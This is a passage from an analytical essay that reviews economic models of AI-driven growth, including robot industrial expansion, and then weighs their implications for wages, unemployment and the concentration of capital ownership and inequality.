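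where h is the weight of human labour in production and c the weight of computers. (The 0.5 is what remains after other capital, which has a weight of one-half.) Before machine intelligence, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, which gives 4.3 percent. Once machines can do every job, the weight of human labour moves to computers, so h falls to zero and c rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, with a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

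All of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stayed constant, growth with machine intelligence would be 1% / 0.23, or 4.3 percent again, because Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, so machines that build more machines run into diminishing returns. That assumption is cautious, but the model also makes a generous one. It assumes a machine worker costs the same as a computer, so a robot's body would also have to halve in price every two years. The prices of motors and steel have no record of falling that fast. If prices halved every four years instead, growth would be about 25 percent.

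### GATE and its $25 trillion

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment drives prices down. Investment in chips and research adds to "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks and more digital workers can run. Those workers raise output, and part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

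In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that under their model's default settings, world output grows more than 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent a year when it can do 50 to 70 percent. They also tried a version in which AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever get past 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks find no others. Output still grew 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

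These rates look hard to reconcile with weak links, which should keep the gains from partial automation small. Part of the explanation is that GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. With that elasticity, their formula gives a one-off gain of about 75 percent from automating 30 percent of labour without limit, if the freed workers all move to other tasks. Spread over three years, that is about 20 percent a year. GATE's high rates at partial automation could therefore last only while AI keeps taking over new tasks.

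The model's investment figures are harder to believe. In the model, a planner who knows the future and wants to maximise people's consumption over time makes all the decisions. This planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, the Stargate data-centre project, which seemed enormous when OpenAI announced it, was a plan for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so full automation would justify a huge investment up front. They take the gap between the model and reality as some evidence that the world invests too little.

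A better explanation is that the model leaves out robots. Epoch AI says so, and calls the immediate jump in spending unrealistic. A large part of the $50 trillion goes to people who lift, drive, cook and build, and AI can't replace them without robots. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, adds that it isn't obvious that companies do too little AI research, because they don't bear the risks it creates. Golub would also like to see how taxes and subsidies on investment change the results.

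GATE is also cautious in assuming that AI doesn't speed up research outside AI itself. According to the technical paper on *GATE*, this is partly because including that effect often makes the model's output infinite. But Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23 percent world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

### Why a robot's payback time misleads

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. One that could replace workers would return 200 percent a year and pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots could double within months even if the robots' earnings were the only funding for expansion. Outside investment would presumably speed this up. Duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours,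 which suggests that much faster copying is physically possible, although duckweed can grow without industrial materials such as steel.

The payback time shows that people would want to buy robots, but it is a poor guide to how fast the economy could grow, because the steel, workshops, machine tools and electricity that robots need have to multiply too. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for these inputs. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables list the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. From both sets of tables, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries together could grow if machines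 did all the work and used today's methods.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the essay, adds the obstacles one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuel costs double | 1.4 | 1.0 |
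| Building takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row corresponds to growth of 26 and 38 percent a year. In these calculations, a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still takes about a year to double because robots are only 1.4 percent of its output, while construction and machinery are more than a third.

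Binder's estimate is the most useful of those discussed here because it covers the whole supply chain and assumes no new inventions, but it assumes that machines can do every job in that chain. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would require a great many people to retrain in a few years.

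Growth could also be faster than the table shows, because today's factories are designed for expensive workers and cheap loans. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that output could double every four to eight months with better-suited methods. Some of these methods are old. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton than a modern one, which would make economic sense again if labour cost almost nothing. The gains from longer-established sources, such as no longer needing offices, are fairly safe, but others rest on guesses about how lightly a machine can be built before it breaks too often.

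The row for consumption is the least certain. One reader of the series wondered who would buy a car every other day, and others replied that the buyers could be states in an arms race. Binder also relies on competition. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. This is a good reason to expect high investment between rivals, but a weaker one in a world at peace, where people might prefer to enjoy the output.

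### Starting from today's factories

The United States could not immediately start doubling its output every year, because it would first have to build the machines that make machines. Machinery is about 1 percent of what it produces, but would be 17 percent in an economy growing as fast as possible. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. Saving more than 70 percent of output would not shorten this, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster.

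Robot production also starts from a small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Factories also made 570,000 robotic arms, a mature product whose output doubles only every eight years.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. When war created a similar surge in demand, American output of fighter planes went from growing 25 percent a year to nearly tripling every year. A factory for humanoid robots would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, and current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.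 They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

Making ten million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, but it would add few workers to a world with billions of them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months, to match the human population in 2050. However, robots could matter economically long before then, because one that runs day and night works more than four times as many hours as a person. Denain and Rivière also assume that people run the factories throughout, and expect robots that build robots to shorten these times after the first few waves.

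### What would slow growth and what would cap it

Construction time lowers the growth rate for as long as it lasts. A factory that opens today was paid for by the smaller economy of a year or two ago. If κ is the growth rate when new capital works immediately, and τ is the delay in years, the actual rate g satisfies

g = κ × e^(−gτ)

With a delay of six months and κ at 1, the growth rate g is 0.70 and output doubles every 12 months. If machines became ten times as productive, raising κ to 10, g would rise only to 2.65 and output would double every three months. As machines improve, growth therefore depends more on the delay and less on their productivity. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, close to the six months assumed here, but most factories take one or two years.

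Regulation can either postpone growth or slow it permanently. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates, in its simplest calculation, that investing 13 percent of GDP in automated industry would double total output in about five years, and that investing 0.1 percent would do so in about twelve. A rule that blocked 99 percent of the investment would therefore delay that doubling by only seven years. Slow permits would have a more lasting effect on growth, because they would lengthen every round of construction. If each new building came into use two years late, the doubling time would rise from about 10 months to 17.

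Binder thinks no ban would hold, since an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some government would want the profits. This argument is less convincing for chips, because only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the most advanced ones. A few governments acting together could therefore hold back everyone else for some time.

Chip plants are also slow to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, broke ground in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. If the economy doubled every year, it would be 11 times as large by the time a plant that took three and a half years to build was finished. Builders could allow for this by starting many more plants early on. When a reader raised the problem, Binder replied that this would be affordable because chips are a small share of all capital. The reader answered that money may not be enough to expand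 such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder hadn't studied chips in detail, and the tables may combine them with other products in a larger sector. For the first few years, chips would have to come from plants that already existed or were nearly finished, however much was spent on new ones.

How much electricity AI workers would need depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. In Binder's central case, a server that draws 12 kilowatts does the work of about 130 people, or roughly 90 watts each. A billion such workers would use 90 gigawatts, while the world's power stations produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. A billion robot bodies at one kilowatt each would need about 1,000 gigawatts. But estimates of the computing needed to match a brain vary by a factor of ten thousand. If the true figure were a hundred times Binder's, a billion AI workers would need two and a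 half times all the electricity the world now generates. Electricity would seriously slow growth in the first few years, when power stations are the slowest part of industry to multiply, but it would not cap output until fuel, land or heat limited how much could be generated.

Most minerals would get only somewhat more expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, these costs and more expensive iron would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77. But producing enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar power with batteries would lower the growth rate to 0.45, and switching to nuclear would lower it to 0.50, so output would double about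 every year and a half. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little.

Land does limit the level of output. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Generating today's electricity this way would take about 350,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Germany. Generating a hundred times as much would take nearly a quarter of all land. Better panels or nuclear power would raise this limit.

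Nuclear power wouldn't help with waste heat, however, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundredfold increase would bring this to 4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. (Solar panels add less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.) If energy use grew 2 percent a year, a hundredfold increase would take more than 230 years. If it doubled in four years, again in two and then about every 15 months, it would take about 12 years. So even on the fast path, output could grow many times over before the planet's size limited it. But exponential growth couldn't last much longer than a decade or two unless industry moved off the Earth or got far more out of each unit of energy.

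### Keeping AI as a tool

People might also choose slower growth by not letting AI act on its own. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimates how much growth they would give up by comparing two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace both and make copies of themselves. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and aligned, and puts no explicit limit on energy.

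Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045 with different settings. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. A few explosive runs pull up the average gap of 3.8 percentage points, and the median gap is 2.6 points. Those runs distort GDP in 2045 even more. On average, Agent World's GDP ends up 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a gap of 2.6 points over 20 years, which is closer to a typical run, would make it only about 1.7 times as large. In 2 percent of the runs, Tool World comes out ahead.

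These rates are far below Binder's, even though AI can fully replace workers in both models. Sytsma's economy saves only 20 to 30 percent of its output and spends at most 10 percent on computing hardware, and the averages include the early years, when there are few agents. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support, and Sytsma tries values for this that differ by a factor of a thousand. Knowing the true value would explain more about the gap than the 3.8-point figure does.

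The report also calculates that, to make up for the lost output, the benefits of staying in Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk.

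## What would happen to wages and jobs

AI agents may make the economy much richer, but wages won't necessarily rise. Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Economists call this the displacement effect. The machine also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more, which increases demand for human work on the remaining tasks. This productivity effect raises wages. For two centuries it has usually been stronger than the displacement effect, which is why people earn far more than their ancestors did even though machines now do most of their ancestors' work.

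### Ten workers and ninety machines

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, combine both effects in one model. A small economy shows how it works. It has ten workers, 90 machines and ten equally important tasks. A machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, and can't do the other tasks at all. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a shortage in any one task holds back the rest. Let a be the automation share and k the number of machines per worker, here 9. The model then gives

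output per worker: Y = 1 / (a²/k + (1 − a)²)

wage = (1 − a)² × Y²

as long as a worker earns more than a machine does.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines on each of these | Workers on each other task | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 18 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 7 | 13 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 8 | 11 | 5 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
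| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 workers or machines per task | none left | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

The first five steps put idle machines to work and let the workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Human work still limits output, so most of the gain goes to workers, and the wage more than triples. Between automating the seventh task and the ninth, output rises another 44 percent while the wage falls by 77 percent. By then all ten workers are doing the last human task, which is no scarcer than the others. One more worker adds exactly as much output as one more machine, so employers pay the same for both, and automating the tenth task changes nothing.

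Wages can also fall more suddenly than this. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the elasticity is 0.2 and there are ten machines for each worker. Wages rise faster and faster until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, so nobody could predict the fall from the wage trend alone. Wages then lose about 85 percent of their value as machines take over the next eight percentage points of tasks.

### The race between automation and saving

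The example unrealistically keeps the number of machines fixed. If the ten workers had 900 machines instead of 90, the wage with nine tasks automated would be 28 instead of 1, because labor for the last human task would be scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether people build machines faster than they automate new tasks. But once machines can do all ten tasks, the wage is 1 regardless of the number of machines.

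Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. Two of their dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, for ever | rise about as fast as output, at some 2% a year |
| Bout of automation | many tasks at once, then a slow trickle | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
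| Baseline AGI | everything within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | everything within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |

In the first two scenarios, some tasks always remain for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* concludes from them that wages may fall "even if full automation is never reached", provided automation is fast enough.

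Korinek and Suh also work out how fast that is. Let x again be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and G the rate at which the economy can grow by accumulating capital once machines do nearly everything. With their settings G is 18 percent a year and σ is 0.5. In the long run:

- If x is below (1 − σ) × G, or 9 percent, wages grow at x/(1 − σ). Faster automation then means faster wage growth.
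- If x is between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow at (G − x)/σ. They still rise, but each further increase in x slows them down.
- If x is above 18 percent, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

In the middle range wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share must shrink towards zero. (The paper has it going to one, which looks like a slip for the capital share.)

Jones and Tonetti put x at 1.7 percent a year since 1950. In this model, automation could therefore speed up fivefold and still raise wages faster than it does now. But that margin depends on the generous assumption that a machine produces half its own value every year, which makes G 18 percent. If the economy needed $3 of capital for each dollar of output instead of $2, the two thresholds would drop to about 5 and 10 percent.

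With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage collapses to about 36 percent of its initial level and stays there while output grows 18 percent a year. The wage doesn't recover because the main version of the model holds technology fixed and lets only the number of machines grow, which is a strange assumption for a world with AGI. In an extension where machines also do research, the floor under wages rises with technology. Wages would return to their initial level once technology became 2.8 times as productive, which would take 11 years if it improved 10 percent a year and 52 years at 2 percent. The permanent stagnation is therefore the least believable part of the result, but even a decade of much lower pay would be bad for workers.

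A government could try to prevent the fall in wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who cared only about wages would let automation proceed unhindered until year 14 and then hold it back, and wages would keep growing exponentially. The lost output would be small at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all of its potential output. Few governments could sustain that for long, particularly if a rival did not slow down. Korinek and Suh suggest a milder option, which is to reserve some "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people. They concede that human judges might become hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer.

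### Pay tied to the price of computing

Korinek and Suh treat a machine worker as one more piece of capital. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks how much computing it takes to replace a particular person. In his model AGI can do any work, including physical work, but only by using compute that could have done something else. The long-run wage of someone whose work machines also do is

wage = A × C

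where C is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do, and A is what a unit of compute produces elsewhere in the economy.

Suppose the compute needed to replace an engineer for an hour could earn $60 in another use. Hiring the engineer frees that compute, so competition between employers pushes the hourly wage up to $60. It can't go higher, because at $61 the employer would use the machine. Human work keeps its value, but wages no longer rise as the economy grows. Output still grows with the quantity of compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

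Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in their *Discussion* of the paper that these predictions concern a world with abundant compute. Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of when that might be. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^26 to 10^28 for eight billion brains. He puts the computing capacity of the world economy at 10^21, based on a count from early 2023. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, machines would match humanity in total after computing capacity doubles 16 to 23 times. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen between 2032 and 2036. The labour share could then be at most half, and five doublings later at most 3 percent. This assumes that the pace holds for another decade, that AGI exists by then and that Restrepo's range for the brain is right. The estimate suggests that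 the labour share could stay substantial for years after the first AGI and then fall quickly.

Some of the work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay human. Fortune (2026) reported that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that *much* of today's work *may* never be automated. The prospect is also less comforting than it sounds, because these jobs stay with people when so many are available to do them that their wages are too low to justify using compute.

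The paper's most hopeful result is a proof that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and went on producing as they always had, they would earn what they used to earn. Since anyone could do this, the AGI economy has to pay workers as a group at least as much.

Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two compare wages after AGI with different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI contains no compute or other capital, so his proof guarantees only that wages won't fall below what people can produce unaided. In the example with ten workers, that amount is 1, the wage in the first row of the table. The wage in the last row is also 1, so the guarantee holds even though wages have fallen by more than three-quarters from their peak. Workers today are somewhere in the middle of the table,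 with tractors, offices and trucks that raise the value of their labour. To keep their current wages in a zone without AGI, they would need to rent that equipment at the old rates, but its owners could earn more elsewhere. Restrepo grants that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. I would therefore not take the proof as evidence that today's wages are safe.

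The path wages take to their long-run level depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce in the meantime. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford the compute, so wages change without sudden jumps and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are scarce and compute is plentiful, firms can automate a task everywhere as soon as someone works out how. People whose skills still have no substitute earn a large premium, then lose it abruptly when the last of their tasks is automated. In Korinek and Suh's version with unequal skills, a shrinking group of workers earns more and more, while everybody below them is paid what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. In both papers, average pay can therefore look healthy while most people's pay is falling.

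### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have well-paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Even a superintelligence can't do everything at once, so it should leave people the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Benzell and Fradkin illustrate the argument with ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Humans could gain from trading with ants, however small and weak the ants are, because human time has other uses.

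The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it is little help in predicting wages. It explains which job people do, while the pay for that job depends on the price of compute. Suppose a server can draft 1,000 contracts or answer 1,000 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The server is 1,000 times as fast at contracts but only 100 times as fast at letters, so the person should answer letters. If an hour on the server costs $5, each letter costs half a cent, and the person earns 5 cents an hour. The person still gains from trade, because 5 cents buys ten contracts and they could have drafted only one in that hour. But nobody can live on 5 cents an hour. If the server cost $5,000 an hour, the person would earn a comfortable $50 an hour for the same work.

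The calculation assumes that some servers answer letters too. While servers were so scarce that all of them worked on contracts, only people would answer letters, and they could charge more. Restrepo explains that this can't last if letters are essential to growth, because as contracts multiply and the number of letters stays fixed, an additional server becomes worth more answering letters. He adds that even in the textbook trade theory, both sides don't necessarily specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

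Comparative advantage protects wages only as long as machines are scarce, or expensive to run, compared with people. That protection also depends on machines and their owners respecting people's property and right to trade, because Ricardo's theory doesn't cover a party that can take what it wants.

### Horses, sailboats and robot immigrants

The opposite argument is that machines will permanently replace human workers, as engines replaced horses. Trammell and Korinek observe that real spending on horses has risen and fallen since then but hasn't approached zero, and the same is true of sailboats. Horses and sailboats do a much smaller share of the work than they once did, but buyers still want them, partly for qualities that engines and motorboats lack.

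If the same happened to people, wages would stagnate rather than vanish. If real spending on human labour and the population both stayed constant, the average wage would too, while the rest of the economy multiplied. Horses fared worse, because breeders produced far fewer of them once a horse's work no longer paid for its feed. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines that replace them.

In such an economy, people might sell childcare, sport, art and religious services, where customers may care that a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek say economic theory can't predict what these "old-fashioned" services will cost. It can show how much depends on machines being imperfect replacements for people. If the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is ε, and nothing else changes, wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by ε. If output grew 18 percent a year and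 ε were 5, which would make people and machines very close substitutes, wages would still grow 3.6 percent a year, nearly twice the historical rate. If ε were 20, they would grow 0.9 percent a year, and with perfect substitution they wouldn't grow at all. The labour share falls towards zero in all these cases. People who expect wages to soar and people who expect them to collapse disagree mainly about ε, which nobody can measure for machines that don't exist yet.

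Robots also resemble immigrants in some ways. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the newcomers. If they have different skills, some existing workers lose, but total pay for the existing workforce rises. Unlike immigrants, however, robots are themselves capital. An investor can spend the same money on a robot or on a van for a human plumber, and as robots improve, more of the money goes to robots. Trammell and Korinek call this "labor-depleting" technology because workers end up with less equipment than before.

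In their example, wages rise only if the technology that workers use improves faster than α/(1 − α) times the rate at which robots improve, where α is the weight of equipment in production that also uses workers. With α at one-third, the factor is one-half. If robots became 10 percent more productive each year, the technology that workers use would have to improve by more than 5 percent a year for wages to rise. Labour-augmenting technology has historically improved by about 2 percent a year.

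Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse, because a growing number of robots would compete with people for them. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals account for a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario. That share is probably too high, since Trammell and Korinek put the share of all natural resources below 5 percent and see no sign that it is rising.

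### Three scenarios for 2030

All these models predict where wages end up, but they mostly leave out who loses a job along the way. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues cover only the years to 2030, but they include unemployment. Anthropic's own institute published them, and it has an interest in the subject because Anthropic sells the kind of AI they describe. Korinek and Restrepo also sit on the company's Economic Advisory Council. A forecast that AI will bring 15 percent growth might help Anthropic promote its product, but a forecast of mass unemployment among office workers seems less likely to.

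In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive workers, the roughly 62 percent of workers who have management, professional, sales and office jobs. It doesn't affect the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and cleaners. In 2030, AI performs 4 percent of the economy's labour tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, AI does half of these tasks alone, and one new human task appears for every two that it automates. In the extreme scenario, it does 90 percent of them alone, and no new human tasks appear.

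| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages, cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
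| Wages, other occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour income compared with no AI | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income compared with no AI | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, though the public's median answers come closest to the substantial one.

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group receive almost the same income as they would have without AI, because labour's share of income is a quarter smaller but the economy is a third larger. Nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Among workers, the cognitive group's total pay is 31 percent lower, and the other group gains nearly the same amount of money. An electrician earns a third more than without AI because demand for electrical work is higher in the richer economy and few accountants can quickly learn to do it.

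The split between lower wages and lost jobs depends on how fast pay adjusts. In the model, by assumption, half the gap between the actual cognitive wage and the wage that would keep everybody employed closes each year. If wages adjusted at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent below the path without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would hold up and unemployment would reach 24 percent. The 17.9 percent in the table is therefore less certain than the overall loss to cognitive workers, whether through lower wages or lost jobs.

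Even the direction of the average wage is uncertain. AI increases the demand for capital, and if savers and investors can't supply enough of it, capital becomes expensive and workers bear part of the cost. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, which leaves the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7 percent above the path without AI. If the stock grew only 1 percent, the average wage would be 9.2 percent below that path. If capital were available without limit at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent above it. They admit that the 3 percent figure isn't measured and is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend it by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing hardware and that builders can install it within a year or two.

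AI that is only slightly cheaper than human labour can hurt workers more than AI that is much cheaper. If a machine does a task for $95 that a firm used to pay workers $100 to do, the $95 goes to the machine's owner and the economy gains only $5. If the machine does it for $20, workers still lose the $100, but the $80 saved creates demand for other work. In one variant of the substantial scenario, AI replaces more people and creates no new tasks, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP.

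The model has no catastrophes, no recession in which laid-off workers stop spending, and very little feedback from AI to research. In the extreme scenario, extra research raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent, partly because ideas in the model don't make AI itself any better. The model therefore leaves out all of Davidson and colleagues' loops from AI research back to better AI, so growth could be faster than in the table. Including the recession would make unemployment worse.

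The model also leaves out robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Robots matter most for electricians, builders and care workers, the one group that gains. Their 34 percent wage rise lasts only while machines can't do their jobs, and wages that high would give companies a strong reason to develop machines that can. In Restrepo's terms, the rise is a premium that workers earn until the last of their tasks is automated.

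The model may also overstate how much AI can do without robots. Its cognitive group includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, and in the extreme scenario AI can do 80 percent of this group's work, or half of all work in the economy. But in the podcast episode *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (Greenberg, 2026), Korinek estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work and said that the rest needs at least some physical interaction. Both figures could be right, because AI can still automate parts of physical jobs, such as a nurse's paperwork. But if Korinek's estimate is a better guide to what AI can take over by 2030, even the modest scenario, in which AI can do 20 percent of all work, is at the top of that range.

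All three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and hardly differ before the end of 2027. The small effects on employment so far are therefore to be expected under any of them.

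## Who would own the output and what would stay scarce

When machines do most of the work, most of the income goes to their owners. An economy can then become much richer while many households become poorer.

In an economy that produces $100,000 a year per household and pays 60 percent of that in wages, a household that earns the average wage and owns no capital has an income of $60,000. If output rises tenfold, to $1 million per household, and the labour share falls to 5 percent, that household's income falls to $50,000, or 83 percent of what it was. Average capital income per household rises from $40,000 to $950,000.

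If the government taxed capital income at 1.1 percent and paid out the revenue in equal shares, every household would receive the missing $10,000. The table gives the tax rates for higher targets and for a household that has lost all its wages.

| Target for a household without capital | Tax rate if it earns $50,000 | Tax rate if it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Its old income ($60,000) | 1.1% | 6.3% |
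| Twice its old income | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Five times | 26% | 32% |
| Ten times, in step with output | 58% | 63% |

The low rates depend on the tenfold growth. If output only doubled while the labour share fell to 5 percent, the wage would drop to $10,000, and restoring the old income would require a 26 percent tax. Redistribution is therefore hardest if rapid automation brings only slow growth.

The table also assumes that taxes leave growth unchanged, which makes the high rates look better than they would be. When machines build machines, growth depends on how much of their income the owners reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and owners save 80 percent of that. The economy then grows 16 percent a year and is 19 times as large after 20 years. If the households that receive the tax money spend all of it, a tax of 1.1 percent lowers growth only to 15.8 percent. A tax of 58 percent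 lowers it to 6.7 percent, and the economy is less than four times as large after 20 years. Preventing losses would slow growth only slightly, but keeping every household in step with output would slow it a lot unless the households saved much of the money.

### Why the gap might keep widening

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. (Philip Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast.)

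They argue that in the past, saving by the rich tended to correct itself, because extra capital lowered returns and raised wages. Once machines can do all the work, extra capital no longer lowers returns or raises wages by much.

Income would then become about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ownership of the capital that AI makes more productive is even more concentrated than wealth overall. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. About 50 percent of what the poorest half own is property,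 mostly their homes, which contribute nothing to building robots or running data centres.

Differences in saving and returns could then widen the gap every year. Some of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Suppose one family earns 22 percent a year on its capital and saves 90 percent of that income, while a less wealthy family earns 20 percent and saves 70 percent. Their fortunes grow by 19.8 and 14 percent a year. After 50 years, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is 12 times what it was, although the second family is about 700 times richer. The second family loses relative standing and the influence that comes with it, while a family that owns nothing gets none of this growth.

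Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous.

### Replies to the case for a capital tax

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates the essay's prediction that the labour share will fall to zero from its conclusion that only a capital tax can then contain inequality. The distinction is useful because a household without capital loses income as soon as the labour share collapses, but inequality grows without limit only if returns stay high and unequal for a very long time. If land, fuel or waste heat ended fast growth after two decades, the ratio between the two families' fortunes would have grown only 2.7-fold.

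Falling returns wouldn't necessarily help people without capital, though. If land became the bottleneck, income would shift from robot owners to landowners. Wages would rise only if some essential tasks still needed people, and in that case Trammell and Patel's argument wouldn't apply, because they assume that consumers and firms can get a good machine-made alternative to anything people make.

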